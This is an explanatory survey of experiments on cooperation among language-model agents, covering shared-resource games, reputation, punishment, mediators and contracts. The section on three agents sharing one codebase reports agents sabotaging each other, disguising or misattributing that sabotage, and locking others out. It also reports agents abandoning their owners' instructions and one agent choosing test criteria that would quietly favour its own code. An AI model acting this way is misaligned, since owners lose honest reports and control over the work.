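The agents settled at the Nash equilibrium when Yao and colleagues told them to think only about the current round. When the researchers instead explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised the agents to match low bids and punish high ones, the agents approached the best joint outcome. This is weak evidence that they would cooperate without help, because the prompt gave them a cooperative strategy. In larger groups, the prompt worked only if agents could also see one another's bids and not just the total.

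### Sharing a lake

Most language models tested in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) failed to keep a shared lake from running out of fish. In the paper's simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses. The five agents can therefore each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. One equivalent version replaces the lake with a shared pasture, and another with a river that the agents' factories pollute.

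This is a social dilemma even for agents that plan ahead. Suppose one of them catches 11 tons instead of 10. The lake has 98 tons the next month, and the group has to catch 2 tons less to let it recover. If all five share this cut equally, the greedy agent loses 0.4 tons after gaining 1, and the other four lose 1.6 tons in total.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in a twelve-month simulation in which agents shared a resource, such as a lake of fish. GPT-4o kept the resource from collapsing in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, but most models never did so in any run. Some emptied the lake in the first month, which is a poor result even for a selfish agent trying to maximize its total catch. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of overfishing. Agents sustained the resource for longer when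 the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same, and letting them talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. When an agent that aimed only to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%.

Newer models do much better in some versions of this task. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, in groups of four with equal power. Ten preserved the shared pool for all twelve rounds in every run. The eleventh, o4-mini, did so in 40% of runs.

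Part of the reason may be that Borah's game rewards agents for what they leave behind as well as for what they take, while GovSim rewards them only for what they catch. In Borah's game, taking an extra $3 adds 1 to an agent's payoff but reduces its share of the remaining pool by 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. If the group is already taking as much as the pool can replace, the extra $3 also makes the next pool $6 smaller. If all four agents then cut back equally, each loses 0.5, which leaves even the agent that took the extra $3 worse off.

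Survival rates for the same models fell by an average of 73% when Borah let one agent move last and take everything that remained. GPT-5 went from preserving the pool in every run to losing it in every run.

Scarcity also makes the task harder. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a variant of GovSim where each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month and must leave for good if its catch and savings fall short. The agents could talk but could not make binding rules. With plenty of fish, 52.5% of groups completed the twelve months without anyone starving. That fell to 5% when the total supply was just enough for everyone, and to zero when the lake could no longer feed all five agents.

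In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the original GovSim scenarios with a Qwen3.5 model but did not let the agents talk. The resource lasted an average of about three of the twelve months. Asking each agent to predict the others' catches extended this only to about four months. Agents that expected the others to overfish had a reason to take the fish first, so their predictions helped cause the overfishing.

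### Three agents and one codebase

A false belief about other agents can cause a conflict even when no agent started out hostile. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine. Each copy had instructions to use a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

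The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. The cause was other copies following their own instructions, but all the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed the interference was deliberate. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing or made it look as if another agent had done it.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Runs in the fourth group never settled. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

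In many of the truces, the agents realised they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a human to decide. But the 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, a Mythos agent locked the others out before later undoing the lockout. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

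In some truces, the agents may also have stopped serving their owners. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test all three versions and keep the one that performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their owners' instructions. This ended the conflict, but an owner who needed a particular language might have preferred to be asked.

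Every run of the experiment used three copies of the same model, so the results do not show whether Mythos 5 could reach a truce with an agent from another company.

### Identical agents making the same choice

Copies of one model often do the same thing even when they gain nothing from it. In another Anthropic experiment, thirty agents started building a game together at the same time, and eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name. People would probably have chosen more varied names.

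This similarity can overload a system with limited capacity. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on such a system, with no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place as often as thirty times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have handled, so it is unclear how much capacity the agents wasted.

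Anthropic presents this as a failure caused by conformity, but the agents also had an incentive to send too many requests. An agent that sends more requests presumably has a better chance of getting the next free place, while the extra traffic slows everyone down. A varied group of agents could have flooded the system for the same reason. The agents' similarity probably made the flood more sudden, because none held back while the others sped up.

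Incentives and similarity also combined in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk. They all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no scores for this experiment and does not say what set off the defection. The copies chose alike but still defected, which counts against the hope that copies will cooperate because each expects the others to choose as it does.

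Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of similarity in a task where the agents had no conflicting interests. Two agents had to pick up eight balls in ten steps without talking. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. Two agents with identical descriptions and no randomness in their answers almost always made the same choice and completed the task in 0.7% of runs.

Randomness helps, but only up to a point. If both agents choose ball k with probability p_k, the chance that they choose the same ball is

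p_1² + p_2² + … + p_8²

This is smallest when all eight balls are equally likely, and even then it is 1/8. The chance of a collision rises as the balls run out, because the agents have fewer to choose from. If they always choose at random, the chance of picking up all eight balls in four steps is

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%

Yuan and colleagues then called one agent "A0" and the other "A1", which raised success from 0.7% to 92.7%. With the labels "leader" and "follower", success reached 100%. In both cases they also prompted each agent to work out how the team should divide the balls and which part belonged to its own label. With a simpler prompt, "leader" and "follower" did not help at all.

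### Which failures a change in payoffs could cure

A large enough change in payoffs can remove an incentive to defect. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, the fine for defecting would have to be more than 100 points, and in their public goods game, more than 50. They did not test fines, but o1 would probably respond to them, because it mostly chose as a self-interested player would. A small charge for each request might similarly have kept the job queue from flooding.

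Fines are harder to use against deception because somebody has to detect it. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training and suppressing it. But when they compared their automatic checks with human judgments, the check for posts encouraging unsafe behaviour missed four of ten cases. A model trained against such a check might learn to produce posts that the check misses.

Mistaken beliefs need a different remedy. In the codebase conflict, a penalty for locking others out might have reduced the sabotage, but each agent would still have misunderstood why its work kept disappearing. Telling the agents about one another's instructions and giving them someone to ask would have helped more. The owners would also have had to choose one language, because a shared program could not satisfy all three instructions.

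Changing the payoffs does not help identical agents that already want to avoid a collision. In the task with the balls, both agents lost a step whenever they chose the same ball. A larger penalty would not have changed the 1/8 chance of a collision, because neither agent would have known which ball to leave for the other. These agents need something that distinguishes them, such as different roles or an agreed order.

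The simultaneous defection is different because the agents needed to make the same choice. If the payoffs had made cooperation better for each agent, their similarity could have led them all to cooperate.

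## Repeated dealings, reputation and punishment by peers

Agents can sometimes make cooperation worthwhile without help from an authority. If the same two agents keep meeting, each can respond to what the other did last time. Agents that rarely meet twice can learn about each other from each other's earlier partners, and members of a group can accept a loss themselves to make a defector lose points. These methods all depend on how agents react to defection, so a designer has to ask why an agent would bother to react.

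### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose Bill and Rose play the prisoner's dilemma with the caps repeatedly. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Both use permanent retaliation, which means each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

If both keep cooperating, each expects

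2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

If Rose defects, she gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good for Rose as defecting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. At δ = 0.4, defecting is worth slightly more (3.67 against 3.33). She gains nothing by waiting for a better moment to defect, because she faces the same comparison in every round.

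The threat is also credible. Once Bill has started to defect for ever, Rose does better by defecting too, since she gets 1 per round instead of 0. The calculation assumes that the payoffs stay the same. If a lone defector earned 3.5 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 0.6, so an unusually valuable chance to cheat could end a relationship that had survived many ordinary ones.

Permanent defection is an equilibrium too, however likely another round is. If Bill always defects, Rose can only lose by cooperating. She therefore has to guess what kind of partner he is. Starting with cooperation costs her 1 point if he always defects. If he uses permanent retaliation, it gains her 3 points at δ = 0.8, so it is worth trying if she thinks there is at least a 25% chance that he does. In general, the chance has to be at least (1 − δ)/δ:

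| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Chance of a retaliating partner needed to start cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

An agent that expects a long relationship with a stranger risks relatively little by testing whether the stranger will cooperate. If the relationship will be short, cooperation may never start, even when it would be an equilibrium, because neither agent trusts the other enough to begin.

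### Axelrod's tournaments

Permanent retaliation is one of many strategies. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0.

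Tit-for-tat, a program by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score among the fourteen entries in Axelrod's first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that entrants in Axelrod's second tournament knew the first fourteen strategies. Many of the new programs would have beaten tit-for-tat in the original field, but it won again, against 62 others.

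Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a match, since it defects only after the partner has. It won because its partners also did well. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it retaliated promptly, forgave, was easy to understand, was not designed to outscore its partner and never defected first.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Borufsen's entry plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile. Knight and colleagues conclude that Axelrod's field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. Several less famous entries did well against a wider range of strategies and when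 moves sometimes went wrong. The tournaments are therefore good evidence for answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, but weaker evidence for tit-for-tat in particular.

### Last rounds and mistakes

When both agents know which round is the last, the threat of retaliation can't deter defection in that round, so both should defect. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last one, so they should defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

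Some models follow the first step of this argument. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 100% in the first round to 57% in the last, probably because its opponents played fixed strategies that included constant defection. Opus cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection.

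An owner who looked only at average cooperation would miss Gemini's last move. A partner that expected that move would have no reason to cooperate in round ten, and perhaps none in round nine.

The usual remedy is to decide by chance after each round whether to continue, so that nobody knows which round is the last. Models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) played fifteen rounds without knowing when the game would end, and cooperated in 89% to 95% of cases up to the last round. This result is only loosely comparable with Affonso's, because the experiments differ in more than the hidden ending. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) varied the ending directly. Qwen 2.5 models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but when the prompt announced the last round, they did not defect in it. They seemed to react to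 the general type of game without working out what the final round implied.

Longer games do not always help, either. In a repeated trust game from *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), most models scored best when games lasted about thirteen rounds on average. Beyond that, longer games helped some models and hurt others.

A random ending also fails if an agent has private information about when it will stop playing. For example, it may know which round is its last because its owner plans to shut it down next week.

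Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. If two agents use permanent retaliation and each defects by accident in 1% of rounds, their cooperation has a 37% chance of lasting fifty rounds. Tit-for-tat is less drastic, but after one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. Each then alternates between earning 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 per round instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

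Agents can recover by overlooking some defections, though too much forgiveness invites exploitation. Suppose an agent forgives a defection with probability q. Its partner saves 1 point by defecting now, but expects to lose 2(1 − q) points in the next round, if there is one. Defecting does not pay as long as

2δ(1 − q) ≥ 1

At δ = 0.8, the agent can forgive up to 37.5% of defections. At δ = 0.5, it cannot afford to forgive any.

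The models Affonso tested forgave much less than this. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5% of defections and Gemini 3 Flash after 0.3%. These averages include opponents that defected constantly, so the models may forgive a first defection more often than that.

### What a record has to show

In a market with thousands of agents, two that meet once may never meet again, so the victim of a defection may be unable to retaliate. Through reputation, also called indirect reciprocity, the defector's next partner can retaliate on the victim's behalf if it can see the defector's record.

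The simplest record lists what an agent did. Suppose Rose refuses to give her cap to Bill, who has cheated several others. Her record now shows a refusal, just like his. If there is a next round, her partner may refuse her in turn, and she would lose 2 points. At δ = 0.8, that is an expected loss of 1.6 points, more than the 1 point she saved by refusing Bill. She therefore does better to give him the cap, and if everyone reasons this way, Bill can go on cheating.

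A record that also shows whom Rose faced solves this problem, because her next partner can see that she refused a known cheat. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, describe several rules for turning such records into reputations. In their model, one agent decides whether to help another, and a rule then rates the agent that made the choice:

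| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under image scoring, Rose gets a bad name for refusing Bill because only the act counts. Under shunning, she gets one for meeting him, whether or not she helps him. Simple standing and stern judging don't give her a bad name for refusing. Stern judging also gives a bad name to anybody who helps Bill. This matters because agents that always cooperate are second-order free riders, who leave the punishment of defectors to others.

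The richer record is harder to keep. An observer judging Rose needs to know Bill's reputation, which depends on how he treated earlier partners and on their reputations, so one wrong entry can distort many later judgments. Tewolde and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether reputation systems should include this information, and that people seem to judge mostly by the act alone.

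A good rule does not guarantee cooperation. Smit and Santos point out that universal defection is stable under every rule, since an agent that started helping others would lose something by helping and get nothing back. When they let simulated agents learn by trial and error, the agents cooperated less on average than the stability analysis suggested. If helping brought only a small benefit, some agents had to be cooperative from the start.

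### Returning under a new name

A bad reputation doesn't deter an agent that can discard it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a market in which each agent has a reputation score that starts at 1. After each trade, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent kept its side of the deal. Ten defections in a row lower the score to 0.35. In an open market with this rule, the agent could return to 1 by registering again.

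In the game with the caps, an agent that took a new name after each round could defect against a trusting partner every time and earn 3 per round, while honest agents earned 2. The game would have to deduct more than 1 point for each new name to make this less rewarding than honesty.

The market could instead make newcomers earn trust. Suppose every new agent has to cooperate once with a partner that defects, so it gets 0 in its first round. A cheat that keeps changing its name then gets 3 and 0 alternately, which is no better than steady cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. But every honest newcomer also loses 2 points compared with an established agent. A persistent identity, which an agent cannot shed or replace, avoids this loss.

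It is not obvious whether an AI agent's reputation should attach to a single copy of the agent, its public name or its owner. A record attached to one copy means little, because the owner can quickly start another. If the record is attached to the public name, the owner can change the model behind it. Affonso found that GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50% of cases and its successor, GPT-5 Mini, in only 6%. After such an upgrade, an agent would keep its reputation but behave quite differently. Attaching the record to the owner addresses both problems. It also works for an agent that is about to be shut down, because the owner will still be there to bear the consequences. However, it requires some way of verifying who the owner is.

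### Dropping bad partners

Agents that can choose their partners can punish at little loss to themselves. If Rose refuses to deal with Bill, he keeps his own cap, worth 1 to him, which is what he would get under permanent retaliation. Rose can earn 2 with someone else who cooperates. But Bill can also look for a new partner, and if that partner knows nothing about him, he can earn 3 again. Partner choice therefore works best when agents also share information about one another.

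*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combined the two in a system called RepuNet. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini rated each other after every encounter, in words and with a score from −1 to 1. They could gossip about an agent they had met, and decided whom to stay connected to. The three scenarios were a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary scheme to save electricity, and an investment game in which one agent could break its promise to share the proceeds. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

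| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving electricity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ng and Shen attribute the rise from 19% to 85% to the agents' ability to cut links with defectors. The experiment does not isolate the effect of that ability, because the full system also added ratings and gossip. Ratings seem to have mattered most, since participation fell to 29% without them. Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive and so gave few warnings.

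The population was also unusually favourable, because Ren and colleagues instructed ten of the twenty agents to be altruistic and the other ten to be self-interested. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies gossip among agents that are all self-interested, criticises RepuNet for relying on these altruists. But the altruists cannot account for the whole result. If 85% of the agents joined the electricity scheme, at least seven of the self-interested ones must have joined.

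Dropping a partner works as a punishment only if the group can exclude it from the benefits of cooperation. An agent that overfishes a lake still benefits when the others limit their catch, even if none of them will deal with it.

### Who pays for punishment

In the three-player public goods game, an agent that stops contributing in protest also hurts those who contributed. A fine can target only the defector. Keeping a unit leaves a player 0.5 better off than contributing it, whatever the others do, so a fine of more than 0.5 makes contributing the better choice. With a fine of 0.6, a lone defector gets 1.4 instead of 2, which is less than the 1.5 it would have earned by contributing.

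In many experiments, a punisher gives up 1 point to take 3 from its target, so it gives up 0.2 to impose a fine of 0.6. If the game ends there, the punisher gains nothing in return. Selfish agents would therefore not punish, and a defector that knew this would ignore the threat.

Repetition gives agents a reason to punish. If a fine persuades the defector to contribute again, each of the other two players gains 0.5 in every later round, which soon exceeds the 0.2 the punisher gives up to impose the fine. But each would rather the other did the punishing, because a second-order free rider, who leaves punishment to someone else, benefits from the same contributions and keeps the 0.2. The group therefore still faces a dilemma over who punishes, though it is smaller than the original one over contributing.

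Keeping up a group of punishers takes few resources while everybody contributes, because there is nobody to punish. But agents that would never punish then do exactly as well as those that would, so they can become common without anyone noticing, and the next defector may go unpunished.

Agents could also fine those who fail to punish, but someone would have to pay to impose those fines too. When punishment means refusing help, a reputation rule such as stern judging gives agents a better incentive to punish, because an agent that helps a defector damages its own reputation.

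### Corrupted by Reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running on the same model played fifteen rounds. In each round, an agent first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

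If all seven agents joined the same group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, so it gained 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. The other six could remove that advantage by spending one token each to fine the agent a total of 18.

The agents could not talk, and their ID numbers changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation. The prompts explained the rules without giving the agents a goal.

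| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
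| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The four traditional models contributed between 69% and 94% of their tokens, with an average of 77% across models. The reasoning models contributed between 27% and 63%, with an average of 48%. People in the 2006 experiment on which the design was based contributed about 92%.

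One o1-mini agent's explanations show how the sanctions failed. It joined the group with sanctions in the first round and contributed 10 tokens, but punishments left it with a loss of about 11. It then moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing and explained that this maximised its own payoff. Punishment drove the agent away instead of making it contribute more, which suggests that fines deter only agents that cannot easily leave.

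The paper's title attributes the free-riding to reasoning, but the evidence for that is mixed. o3-mini's contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 12.6 at high effort. The high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run. The traditional and reasoning models also differ in other ways, such as their training. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed how much the pool grew, the cost of punishment and the wording of the prompt, Llama kept cooperating and o1-mini kept free-riding, though they ran each variation only once.

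High contributions did not always make a group better off. If nobody contributed or punished, each agent would earn 40 tokens per round. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned 37, so they lost more through punishment than they gained from the pool. GPT-4o contributed less than the other traditional models but earned the most, because its agents never punished anyone.

People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite. Rewards and fines can both make contributing worthwhile, but agents have to keep paying rewards for as long as they want cooperation, while they seldom have to impose a fine that works. The traditional models' groups also contained no agents that contributed 5 tokens or less, so their success does not show whether they would have paid to punish a persistent free rider.

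### Later tests of punishment

Later experiments no longer let agents choose between groups, and instead compared games with and without punishment. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had groups of four agents play ten rounds, using open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The option to punish raises contributions in human experiments, but here it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, in one case by 53% of the agents' tokens. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in the two that never punished.

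Several of these models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, so they had little room to improve. Punishment may also have had little decline to prevent. People's contributions tend to fall over repeated rounds, but Teo found that contributions from Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose, regardless of model size. This helps explain why punishment brought few gains, but not why it brought losses.

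In at least one counterexample, a public goods game in *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents punished low contributors early on and did not punish again, yet contributions stayed higher than in a game without punishment. Punishment is supposed to work this way, with a brief loss followed by lasting cooperation.

Some further evidence links reasoning to defection. When Bin Tareaf told Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, its cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell by 99 percentage points. But listing the same two options in the opposite order, which has no bearing on strategy, also reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Tewolde and colleagues, who told their agents to pursue their own payoffs, found that newer models defected in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first. The gap that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in early 2025 may therefore reflect those models, and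 prompts that left the goal open, more than reasoning in general.

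## Mediators, contracts and payments

When agents rely on their peers to punish defection, each agent must decide after a defection whether punishing it is worthwhile. Setting the consequences before play removes that decision. Agents can let a mediator act for them or sign a contract that penalizes defectors, or an outside planner can add rewards and fines. These designs can work even in a single round between strangers. Tewolde and colleagues found that capable LLM agents cooperated more with mediators and contracts than with repetition or reputation.

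### Letting a mediator act

A mediator is a third party that agents may let act for them under a plan published in advance. For example, a friend might offer to help Bill and Rose exchange their caps. If both hand over their caps, the friend swaps them. If only one does, the friend gives that cap back. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies such mediators, which cannot force anyone to use them.

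In the prisoner's dilemma, this mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Each agent can now cooperate, defect or delegate. The table lists your payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **You delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

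Delegating earns the same as defecting against a partner that cooperates or defects on its own, and it earns 2 instead of 1 against a partner that also delegates. A suspicious agent therefore risks nothing by delegating instead of defecting. Cooperating without the mediator is the worst option whatever the partner does.

If both agents delegate, neither can gain by leaving. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner defects gets 1 whether it defects or delegates. This equilibrium is fragile as long as the mediator is free. An agent that sees a 10% chance that its partner will delegate expects to gain 0.1 by delegating too. If the mediator charged 0.2, the agent would expect to gain only if that chance were above 20%, and two pessimistic agents would keep defecting.

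Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in arrangements that no group of agents can profitably leave together, which is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. Mutual delegation passes this test in this game. The two agents earn 4 in total, and no other outcome gives them more, so they cannot both do better by leaving.

Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that in every symmetric game, where all agents have the same options and payoffs, some mediator makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and produces the highest total payoff (summarised in Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023, *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Tewolde and colleagues show that, whether or not a game is symmetric, if an outcome is better for every agent than some equilibrium of the original game, a mediator can make that outcome an equilibrium.

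*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a variant that gives agents more control. Each agent submits a move and says whether it delegates. If both delegate, the mediator looks for an outcome that is better for both than the one their moves would produce. Two delegating agents that submit "defect" therefore get 2 each instead of 1. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator leaves the payoffs at 0 and 3, because no change would help both.

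### Free riding on a mediator

With three or more agents, one can stay out and still benefit when the mediator cooperates on behalf of the others. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a public goods game in which three players each have one unit, and each contributed unit returns two-thirds of a unit to every player. If all three delegate and the mediator contributes for them, each ends up with 2 units. If the mediator also contributes when only two delegate, those two end up with 1.33 each. The third gets the same 1.33 and keeps its own unit, for a total of 2.33, so every agent would rather be the one that stays out.

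The mediator can remove this temptation by contributing for a pair only 75% of the time. The outsider then expects 1 + 0.75 × 1.33 = 2, the same as it would get by delegating. Never contributing for a pair would deter free riders more strongly, but it would also let a saboteur do more harm. A saboteur who stayed out would cut the other two agents' payoffs from 2 to 1 each, compared with an expected 1.25 each under the 75% plan.

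Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on their own rewards, together with a mediator that had to learn how to act for them. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without the mediator. When it was available, they delegated to it about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate when both agents delegated and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegated alone.

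The public goods game was harder. The table gives the agents' average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Players | No mediator | Mediator that ignores free riding | Mediator trained to discourage free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

A mediator whose only objective was to maximise the payoffs of the agents that delegated to it was almost useless in the larger groups, because it also had to give other agents a reason to join.

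Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long a decision to delegate lasted. In a three-player game with several steps, the mediator trained to discourage free riding reached a reward of 0.48 when agents could leave at every step and 0.99 when they delegated for ten steps at a time. An agent that can leave at every step will do so whenever a single step is more profitable outside. With a longer commitment, the mediator only has to make delegation worthwhile on average. The longer commitment is also riskier for the agent's owner, because the agent cannot withdraw partway through if the mediator starts to make mistakes.

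### A contract that compensates the victim

A contract leaves agents free to choose their own moves but transfers payoffs between them afterwards. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that defects alone pays its partner 1.5. With the payoffs from the caps, the defector keeps 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and its partner gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5.

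| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **You defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Once both agents have signed the contract, each earns 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperation is therefore the dominant choice, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. When both cooperate, neither pays the other.

Let p be the payment. Cooperating is better against a cooperating partner if 2 > 3 − p, and against a defecting partner if p > 1. The first condition also simplifies to p > 1, so the payment works only if it is more than 1. At exactly 1, the agents are indifferent.

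The two conditions correspond to two reasons for defecting, which Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) call greed and fear in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. With the caps, both equal 1. If a lone defector earned 3.5 instead of 3, greed would rise to 1.5 and fear would stay at 1, so the payment would have to exceed 1.5.

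It also matters who receives the money. If a lone defector paid the 1.5 to a charity, greed would no longer be a reason to defect, but the victim would still get 0, so an agent that expected its partner to defect would defect too. Paying the victim instead deals with the fear of a partner's defection because it protects the agent that cooperated.

### Promises that nobody has to accept

Each agent could instead bind itself, without the other's signature. Rose could promise to pay Bill if she alone defects, and Bill could make the same promise to her. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analysed games in which players make such binding promises before they play, and showed that the players do not always reach an efficient outcome, even if they all know the whole game and promises cost nothing to make.

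This can happen in the version where a lone defector earns 3.5. If Bill and Rose each promise to pay 2 after defecting alone, cooperation is dominant for both and each gets 2. But Rose can do better by promising only 1.1. The table gives her payoff first and assumes Bill still promises 2.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1.5 |
| **Rose defects after promising 2** | 1.5, 2 | 1, 1 |
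| **Rose defects after promising 1.1** | 2.4, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

With the smaller promise, Bill still gets more by cooperating (1.1) than by defecting (1). Rose can therefore use her promise to buy his cooperation while defecting herself. She pays him 1.1 and keeps 2.4. Their total falls from 4 to 3.5, but her share rises.

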